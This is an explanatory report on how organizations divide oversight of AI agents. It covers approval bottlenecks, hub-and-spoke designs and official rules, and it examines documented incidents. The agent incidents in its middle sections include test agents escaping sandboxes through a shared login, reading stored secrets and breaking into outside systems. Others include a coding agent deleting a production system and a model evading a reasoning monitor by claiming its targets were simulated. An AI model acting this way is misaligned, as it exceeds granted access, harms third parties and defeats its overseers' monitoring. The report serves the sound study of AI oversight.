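Two fields, "papers complete" and "damage inspected", would prevent the loss. The motor agent would find the second one empty and send the claim to an inspector. But somebody first has to discover that the divisions use the word differently. The easiest way to find this out is to run a few test claims through both agents, from the first letter to the payment, and have staff from both divisions review the results. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend testing the assembled system, because agents that pass their tests individually may still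 fail together.

Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 50 agents form 1,225, not counting groups of three. A central team could start with pairs in which one agent changes data that the other uses to make payments, delete records or grant access. It can find those pairs only if the register records what each agent reads and changes, not just its name and owner.

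### Does slow approval create hidden agents?

A company that reacts to these failures by requiring a central team to approve every agent may cause the opposite problem. If approval takes months, a business unit may build its agent anyway without telling anyone, and the central team then has strict control over only the agents it knows about.

Reasonable evidence suggests that approval is a bottleneck. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve software whose possible actions they can't list in advance. When official requests are often refused, people have a motive to avoid making them. Avoiding them is also easy, since a consumer can start using a powerful agent without asking a risk department.

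The evidence that people respond to delay by hiding agents is much weaker. Reid and colleagues don't measure how often it happens, and Indiana University's experience suggests a different cause. Its 1,500 unknown servers accumulated while departments were largely free to run their own, so the departments had little need to evade central approval, but they also had no duty to tell the center about them. Agents that arrive inside ordinary office software can go unregistered for the same reason, and faster approval wouldn't reveal them.

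A company can find out which explanation fits by checking whether the teams running unregistered agents had applied for approval. Suppose Tarn searches its network and finds 60 unregistered agents. If the teams behind 40 of them had pending or refused requests, slow approval is a likely cause. If only 5 had ever applied, Tarn probably needs to make registration easier and better known. As with reports of faults, Tarn should promise not to punish people who come forward during the search.

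Delay can also grow quickly when demand exceeds capacity. If a central team can review 20 requests a month and units send 30, the backlog grows by 10 a month. After a year, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about six months. Suppose half of all requests are for low-risk agents, such as one that summarizes public documents, and the company lets units start using these agents as soon as they register them. The team then has only 15 new requests a month to review and can clear the backlog.

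## Who noticed and stopped the agents in documented incidents?

Registers and named owners only help if somebody notices a faulty agent and stops it before it does much damage. A few organizations have published accounts of how this went in practice. Most wrote their own, so they had some reason to present their part favorably. The accounts are usually clearer about what the software did than about who had the authority to stop it.

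### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its order software. The software wasn't an AI agent, but it traded without step-by-step direction and much faster than its owners could follow. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

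The software was a router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 had broken this code's check for whether an order was complete, and Knight had never retested it. When the market opened, the server kept placing orders that other parts of Knight's system had already recorded as filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, and Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

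From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error. This gave them about 90 minutes to prevent the failure, roughly twice as long as it lasted, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of shares building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. The limit was $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would stop the trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate and all passed through this account, they exceeded its limit within the first second.

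Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked properly, which left those servers running the old code too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight evidently could disconnect the router, since it eventually stopped the orders, but no rule required its staff to do so before looking for the cause.

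Other groups at Knight had better safeguards. One trading group had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, and other groups had written procedures for installing code. The router had neither. Knight's compliance department had reviewed controls across the whole firm and missed this gap, so having a central team does not guarantee that good practice spreads. The department mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In the regular reviews that followed, a senior member of the business unit had to approve the control staff's work.

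Knight had also fixed an earlier failure too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. After the 2012 loss, it paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, and agreed to have an outside consultant review its controls.

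### Incidents that a stop button wouldn't have helped

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes on its own, according to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent deleted and recreated the system it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* reports that a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

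Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also calls the report of a second event affecting its cloud business "entirely false".

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, The Decoder reports. Somebody had allowed too much access, whether one blames the agent or the engineer, so this argument matters less than it seems to for deciding who should oversee an agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the system, though a person who knew the system well might have hesitated.

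Authority to stop the agent would have helped little here, because deleting a system may take only moments and most of the 13 hours was probably repair. Narrower access or a second person's approval could have prevented the deletion, and Amazon did introduce mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. In the research on software releases, this kind of review by colleagues did better than review by an outside board. The Stack asked whether the new rule covers access for agents. Amazon also wanted agents to be used widely. Its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for the tool and was tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

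Amazon's retail business also had outages, which the company discussed internally in March 2026. The Financial Times linked them to AI-assisted changes and reported that senior engineers would now have to approve such changes. Amazon says only one of the retail incidents involved AI and denies requiring senior engineers' approval. If Amazon is right, the incidents are mostly evidence about ordinary software changes.

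At Meta, also in March 2026, an agent gave faulty advice, and an employee who followed it exposed data inside the company for about two hours. Because the employee made the change, limiting the agent's permissions would not have prevented the exposure, and halting the agent would not have ended it. Somebody had to notice that the wrong colleagues could see the data and then close off their access. A company that lists only the actions its agents can take will miss this kind of risk, so it may want the same second check on a risky change whether a person or software suggested it.

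### Three early warnings at OpenAI

The most detailed record of missed warnings comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It intended the agents to have no internet access, but it had given them a shared login to an internal software service, which they misused to exchange messages and reach the internet.

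People at OpenAI saw signs of this well before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.

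The third warning was harder to ignore because the agents' activity crashed the service late on 4 July. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, and security tests resumed on 7 July. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

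Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led the two companies to discover, on 20 July, that they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

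OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or what it meant. One group knew about the behavior in May, another knew in June, and a third made the repair in July without all of this information. Coordination failed inside a single company that had professional security staff and working alarms. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called it negligent that the security team knew agents had exploited the service but didn't add monitoring that would catch them doing it again.

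Somebody saw the problem in May, soon after it began, but OpenAI took nearly eight more weeks to treat the agents' behavior as a reason to stop the tests. A company that records only the time to the first alert would have counted this as quick detection.

### Attacks found months later

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own security tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, as soon as it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest happened in April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

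In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Rare events like these are easy to miss in spot checks. The first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. A random check of one run in ten would have had about a 47% chance of including any of the six. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had run.

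The review covered past runs, so nobody at Anthropic stopped these attacks while they were happening. One model broke off its attack when it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from points partway through the attack, it usually carried on, so the company suspects it was luck that the model stopped the first time. In another incident, an outside software registry's automatic checks removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude published it.

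Anthropic, the developer, and Irregular, the tester, shared responsibility. Irregular had built the test environments, and Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either company could have discovered this by checking the connection before the tests. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which ensured that the work had an owner.

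Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that software now watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt common practices, such as verifying that a test is isolated and monitoring it as it runs. The tester still runs the test, but the developer now has more influence over the conditions. A similar agreement between a company and a supplier that runs agents on its behalf would have to settle in advance who checks the connections and who can end a run.

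### A one-hour stop at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own within days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as trying to add malicious code to a public software project. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by an OpenAI model.

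The behavior began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. This resembled federated oversight working well, because security staff spotted the unusual traffic and the test team could work out what the agent was doing.

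Both groups had still missed the behavior for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The most serious attempt failed because an outside volunteer who maintained the software project refused the malicious code, independently of AISI's oversight.

AISI accepts part of the responsibility. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some of its instructions made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. Pinsent Masons notes that the institute did not tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online. But AISI also found that agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so both the developer's model and the tester's settings contributed to the failure.

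Since the incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each test and has begun adding live monitoring. It admits it should have reconsidered its settings sooner as models became more capable. Giving an agent broad access may be reasonable at the time, but someone has to review that choice whenever the agent gets a new model.

### Who may stop an agent, and when they must

In these cases, getting people to stop the software was a bigger problem than having people who could. Knight's technicians tried to fix the router first. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the June alert and let the test continue. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a research cluster.

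For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the July alert and a responder had received it at once, the pause would have come by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. Its new plan specifies who can pause a run, isolate a system and approve a restart. The company describes the overall change as centralizing its incident response.

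Pausing by default isn't always worth it. Suppose Tarn Mutual, the invented insurer, gets ten alerts about its home division's claims agent, each takes six hours to investigate, and only one is real. The faulty agent loses about $1,000 an hour, so pausing it during every investigation saves $6,000, but the nine false alarms hold up valid claims for a total of 54 hours. Tarn might reasonably keep paying small claims and pause only the larger ones. At Knight's rate of loss, letting the agent run during even a few minutes of investigation would cost far more than pausing it.

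Automatic limits would work well for a failure like Knight's, where trading volume was far outside the normal range, but would do little for Tarn, where the invalid payments don't stand out.

Stopping every copy of an agent can take much longer than stopping the first. OpenAI blocked new launches of the test by 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version. A halt is complete only when somebody knows where every copy is running, so stopping agents depends on having a register of them.

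### A fast stop can precede a poor repair

Within about a day of opening an incident for the July crash, OpenAI had a rebuilt service running that closed the route the agents had used. But the agents still had the same unsolvable tasks and no monitor was reading their reasoning, and they soon found another way out. Knight had made a similar mistake in 2011, when it corrected the desk that failed but left the rest of the firm unchanged.

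Finding the cause can take much longer than stopping the harm. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. Under the first explanation, the main fix would have been to seal the tests better, but under the second, Anthropic also needed to change how it trains the models.

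The same problem can affect automated overseers, because one that relies on the agent's own explanation may repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It missed the most worrying of the incidents because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior.

Recreating a failure is one way to test a repair. When Anthropic recreated one misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but not nearly enough for the company to rely on the model alone.

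Anthropic had tried a more thorough repair in April 2026, before it knew of the incidents, when it froze changes to its model-training exercises for about a month. A central team rebuilt the review process, each exercise's makers tested and fixed it, and every repaired exercise needed a new certificate before anyone could use it again. The review flagged more than 10% of the exercises. This division of work is sensible because the makers know what an exercise is for and the central team decides whether it can return to use. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had in June.

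### How far these cases can be trusted

Six organizations are too few to show which arrangement works best, and none of the accounts compares centralized with federated oversight. Three of the cases come from security tests in which the organizers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure falls more than a hundredfold with the setup it uses for ChatGPT, so an insurer's claims agent would probably misbehave in less dramatic ways. But these organizations employ far more AI specialists than most companies do, so an ordinary business might take even longer to notice misbehavior.

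Which cases are known also depends on which companies decided to look. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an incident, and found the fourth case because it was preparing for an outside review. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says Meta also reported in the following weeks that a model had reached real systems during testing. Companies that never searched may have similar incidents in their records.

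Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. OpenAI's central security staff investigated an alert and let the activity continue, so a central team isn't enough by itself. Being close to the agents isn't enough either, since AISI's test team was as close as anyone and looked only after a separate security alert.

The table gives the main facts for each case, with "unknown" where the accounts don't settle the point.

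| Case | Who allowed the access | Who noticed, and how late | Who stopped it, and how fast | What changed in ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Knight's own technology staff ran the router | Senior staff, at the market opening; 97 earlier e-mails went unheeded | Knight, after 45 minutes; who gave the order is unknown | Outside consultant to review controls; new internal owner unknown |
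| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | An engineer had broader access than expected; who granted it is unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours | Mandatory peer review for production access; coverage of agents unclear |
| Amazon retail, discussed March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported senior sign-off, which Amazon denies |
| Meta, March 2026 | The employee used their own access; who approved the agent is unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the exposure lasted about two hours | Unknown |
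| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | OpenAI supplied a shared login; the responsible team is unknown | An internal team, in late May; Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI linked it to its agents | OpenAI's responders, starting five and a half hours after the 19 July alert | More central incident response, with defined rights to pause and restart |
| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | Irregular's environment had internet access by mistake | Anthropic, up to about seven months later | No person during the attacks; Anthropic stopped all such tests on the day its review began | Anthropic took on the repairs and set conditions for outside testers |
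| AISI, July 2026 | AISI deliberately allowed internet access | AISI's security monitoring, up to three days later | AISI, within an hour of the alert | Staff must justify internet access; who approves it is unknown |

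## How do companies, governments and AI developers divide oversight now?

Companies' plans for overseeing agents usually show who decides what more clearly than their accounts of incidents do. In one common plan, called "hub and spoke", a central team (the hub) supplies agents' identities, sets the basic rules and keeps the logs, while the business units (the spokes) decide what each agent is for and supervise it from day to day. This is a form of federated ownership. Many people find it sensible, but its popularity isn't evidence that it catches more faults.

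### One hub-and-spoke design, step by step

AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* describes one such design in unusual detail. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells platforms for running agents, and the design works best for a company that runs its agents on one of those platforms. AWS writes that organizations are "finding success" with this model but gives no figures on faults or losses.

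The hub is a council that sets standards for the whole company. Each business unit appoints a governance lead, who takes part in the council and answers for the unit's compliance. Before a team builds an agent, it searches the company's register for one that already does the job. If it finds none, it checks whether the new agent needs the council's approval. An agent that works entirely inside one unit, and whose failure would harm nobody else, can start without approval, and the platform registers it automatically. The council must review any agent that can change data outside its unit, or whose failure could affect another unit or an outsider.

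Once an agent is running, the council and the unit share the work.

| Task | Central council | Business unit |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Keeps the register, makes registration compulsory and starts regular reviews | Registers its agents; each agent's named owner retires it when it is no longer useful |
| Granting permissions | Sets access policy and issues identities | Requests identities and narrows each agent's permissions |
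| Setting limits | Sets minimum rules that the platform enforces | Adds rules for each agent |
| Watching | Runs shared monitoring and looks for anomalies | Monitors its own agents and investigates local incidents |
| Stopping | Holds a "kill switch" for events that threaten the whole company | Responds first to local incidents and reports those that affect other units |

The last row could cause trouble because AWS makes the unit the first responder but lists the kill switch only among the council's powers. At Tarn Mutual, the invented insurer, the head of claims would not have the authority to stop an agent. A company that adopts the design should give each unit its own switch for its own agents. None of the design's eight functions specifically covers repairing harm to customers, so the company would also have to decide who recovers wrong payments.

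### Which agents need central approval?

AWS sorts agents into four tiers. Agents that deal with customers or affect safety are in the top tier, which requires full central governance, formal certification and a person in the loop. The second tier is for agents that use data from several units, the third is for agents that work inside one unit, and the fourth is for personal assistants that can't write to shared systems. AWS also notes that a very autonomous agent inside one unit may need more governance than a closely supervised one that works across several.

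Tarn's claims agent pays customers, so it would be in the top tier. The council would have to decide whether a $600 payment is consequential enough to need a person's approval. If it is, and a handler takes two minutes per claim, approving the home division's 1,500 daily payments would take 50 hours a day, or about seven full-time staff. That might cost more than the agent saves. If the payment doesn't need approval, the agent would run much as before, except that the center would also monitor it.

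AWS's criteria are unclear about agents that only read shared data. Suppose the home division builds an agent that reads the company's policy database and lists renewals for the division's own staff. Under one criterion, the council would review it because it uses a shared system. But AWS's short rule for applying the criteria covers only agents that can modify data outside their unit or harm others by failing, so this agent might pass without review. The case matters because Tarn's fault started when agents read a shared database that someone had changed. Tarn could let the renewals agent start at once, as long as the register lists the databases it reads.

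AWS treats central control as temporary for most companies, though those under strict regulation may keep it permanently. At first the center approves agents, later it only monitors them, and eventually the units own their oversight and the center audits it. Signs that a unit is ready include two or more quarters without a critical incident and a registration rate above 90%.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. A unit that averages one critical incident a year, at random times, has a 61% chance of getting through any two quarters without one. A unit that doesn't notice its incidents will pass even more easily. Calculating the registration rate also requires knowing the total number of agents, which few organizations can be sure of.

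In *Federated AI Architectures*, Verbraeken and Robin propose a similar division for clients of Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject. Business units build low-risk agents inside the software they already use, such as Salesforce or SAP. Agents that are risky or work across several systems go on a central platform, where central risk, legal and IT teams monitor them.

The two designs differ in how much the center can enforce. In AWS's design, the platform itself applies the company's rules. Verbraeken and Robin think it is usually unrealistic to route everything an agent does through a central gateway when the agent runs inside another supplier's software, so they would have those agents send standardized records to the center instead. The central team may then be able to see a bad action afterwards but not block it, so the unit's own limits matter more.

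### How many companies centralize or federate?

No 2026 survey appears to report what share of companies centralize agent oversight, federate it or leave it to their units. In the largest recent survey, Deloitte instead asked 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries about the maturity of their oversight. Of these leaders, 21% reported a mature governance model for agents, which includes clear limits on what agents may decide alone, live monitoring and a full record of their actions. 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. At least 53% therefore expected that level of use but did not yet have mature oversight.

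All the respondents were directly involved in their companies' AI programs, so they were partly assessing their own work. Deloitte also reports that companies doing well with agents bring IT, legal, compliance and unit leaders together to set policy and manage escalations. That could describe a central committee, a federated arrangement or a joint decision.

In an older McKinsey survey, from July 2024, 1,491 participants described how their organizations managed different parts of AI deployment. Risk, compliance and data governance were often fully centralized. For technical staff and the adoption of AI tools, a mix of central and local control was more common. This fits the hub-and-spoke pattern, but the survey covered AI in general, and agents were still rare in 2024. A company may also organize the writing of AI policy differently from the work of stopping a faulty agent.

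The labels "centralized" and "federated" are also hard to compare across companies, because one with a central policy and local supervisors could use either. A more useful survey would ask who can halt a particular agent, who would receive an alert about it, and who can require another unit to apply a fix made to it.

### What official rules settle

Official texts increasingly require somebody to be responsible for AI, but most leave organizations to decide where that person works.

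| Text | Applies to | What it assigns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum, April 2025 | Federal agencies | A chief AI officer in every agency, and a governance board in the large ones | Who supervises each system from day to day |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk AI systems | Oversight by people with the competence, training and authority for it | Whether they work in the center or a unit |
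| Singapore's framework for agents, January 2026 | Organizations that deploy agents; voluntary | Accountability to the organization, with suggested duties for senior decision makers, product teams, security staff and users | The exact division of decision rights |
| US bank examiners' framework, November 2026 | Examiners of national banks | Attention to who monitors an agent and who is accountable for it | How a bank organizes this |

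The US memorandum centralizes oversight the most. In large agencies, the governance board is led by the deputy head or an equivalent official, who can overrule individual offices. Agencies must follow minimum practices, such as testing before use and human oversight, for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing and track all waivers. This gives the center a record of the systems that differ from the standard, like the list of exceptions at UPS.

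Under the EU AI Act, an organization that uses a high-risk AI system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. Article 26 also requires the people overseeing the system to have the necessary "authority", which someone who can only email another department would probably lack. But as Wang (2026) points out in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, the article lets organizations decide how to arrange their own staff and resources for this oversight. An organization could therefore comply by assigning it to either a central team or a unit's own managers.

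Many ordinary agents fall outside these duties. In insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so Tarn's home and motor claims agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

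Wang compared official texts from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. Under most of them, the organization that uses an AI system is responsible for what the system does, even when another company built the model. Wang favors this arrangement because the developer doesn't know the organization's contracts, customers or local rules. Under Singapore's framework, which is among the clearest examples, a company can't avoid responsibility for a harmful agent by blaming its supplier. The framework doesn't specify which of the company's managers should answer for the agent.

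The newest of the four texts is a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge agents by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people oversee them. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework also covers internal audit and independent challenge. It guides examiners and creates no new rules for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026), so a bank can't treat it as a finished design for oversight.

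### How AI developers divide responsibility

AI developers use their own agents heavily, often before anyone outside the company can. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the most powerful models should divide responsibility for severe risks, such as loss of control over a model. Executives in charge of research or products own the risks their work creates. At least one executive who doesn't run research or products supports and monitors them. An audit function checks the arrangement, and a board committee or similar body oversees it. The first three roles resemble the three lines of defense.

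The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It also concerns much larger risks than a claims agent's mistakes. Still, it separates the executive who monitors a risk from the executives who profit from taking it, and that arrangement would suit smaller organizations too.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers important agents that the company uses only internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, has an input right. It reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The decision right stays with the company's executives, who also answer for its growth, though a board committee can reverse their decision. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

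Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The company has revised the policy many times, and the February 2026 version added regular public reports on risk. Executives normally approve the company's decisions. When a decision relies partly on the argument that a model adds little to the risk other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers.

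Several groups watch the agents that Anthropic's employees use. In February 2026, Anthropic said this oversight included informal observation by staff, automated checks of past coding sessions, checks of proposed code changes and security monitoring. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Employees choose an agent's task, while a central system increasingly sets the protections it runs with.

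Anthropic has sometimes put safety work ahead of its other goals. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on one model after signs that the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April, its security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. The security team had considerably more authority than Wells Fargo's risk officer did. But in its account, Anthropic doesn't say who ordered the February rollback, so it is unclear whether a safety team could have ordered it against the wishes of the people training the model.

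### Controls that did not cover everything

Even a well-staffed central team can miss a whole channel. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The filters guard against misuse by people rather than misbehavior by agents, but agent monitoring can have the same weakness. A company may test its monitor thoroughly on the traffic it receives without discovering that some traffic doesn't reach it.

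Agents can go unmonitored in the same way. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had no monitoring or restrictions, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic's monitoring has also found problems. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified the agencies. Its oversight can therefore catch fairly small misbehavior, but nobody outside the company can tell what share it catches.

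### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House now lists under SpaceX, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of oversight. One aim is to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents.

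The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to several at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer of the accord | Who is responsible | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use | The staff who run the controls | A roadmap by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
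| Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | An internal team | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent assessment of the controls | An outside auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Oversight of the staff, the team and the auditors | An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Hiring an auditor is much easier than completing an audit, and Stan notes that no one has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone testing whether its controls catch a misbehaving agent.

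The internal team's job has also become less clear. In the accord, the team checks whether other people's controls work. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". If one team both monitors a model and checks whether the monitoring works, it will be judging its own work.

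The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, with "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Even a modest common standard may help a company's safety team, because the team can point to the chief executive's public promise.

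### What independence requires

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor might judge controls it helped design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and reports that state what the assessor left out. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because two companies could both say they had an independent audit even if one auditor saw everything and the other saw only a summary.

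The terms of an outside review can limit even a capable reviewer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its review of Anthropic's August risk report entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. An unused veto may do no harm in one case, but a reviewer who hopes for more work might soften a criticism before the company sees it.

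Publishing disagreements is a partial remedy. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with separate reviews by METR and by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every criticism, and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. For a later report, it let the internal team read text that it had removed from the public version. It makes sense to have both kinds of reviewer, because an internal team can often see more and an outsider has less to fear from the company's managers.

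Independence also depends on what the team can do with its findings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes strong protections for a possible national project to build very advanced AI, including a separate risk-monitoring team, protected ways for staff to dissent, and a board of technical experts with legal power to block major decisions. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Most companies don't need a board with powers from Congress, but they could let both groups pause an agent, since a junior engineer may be the first to notice it doing damage.

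Anthropic has adopted a milder version of the staff protections. In early 2026, it expanded the channels for employees to report possible violations of its scaling policy and added an informal way to ask about them. The informal route could be useful because people often notice something odd before they are sure it breaks a rule.
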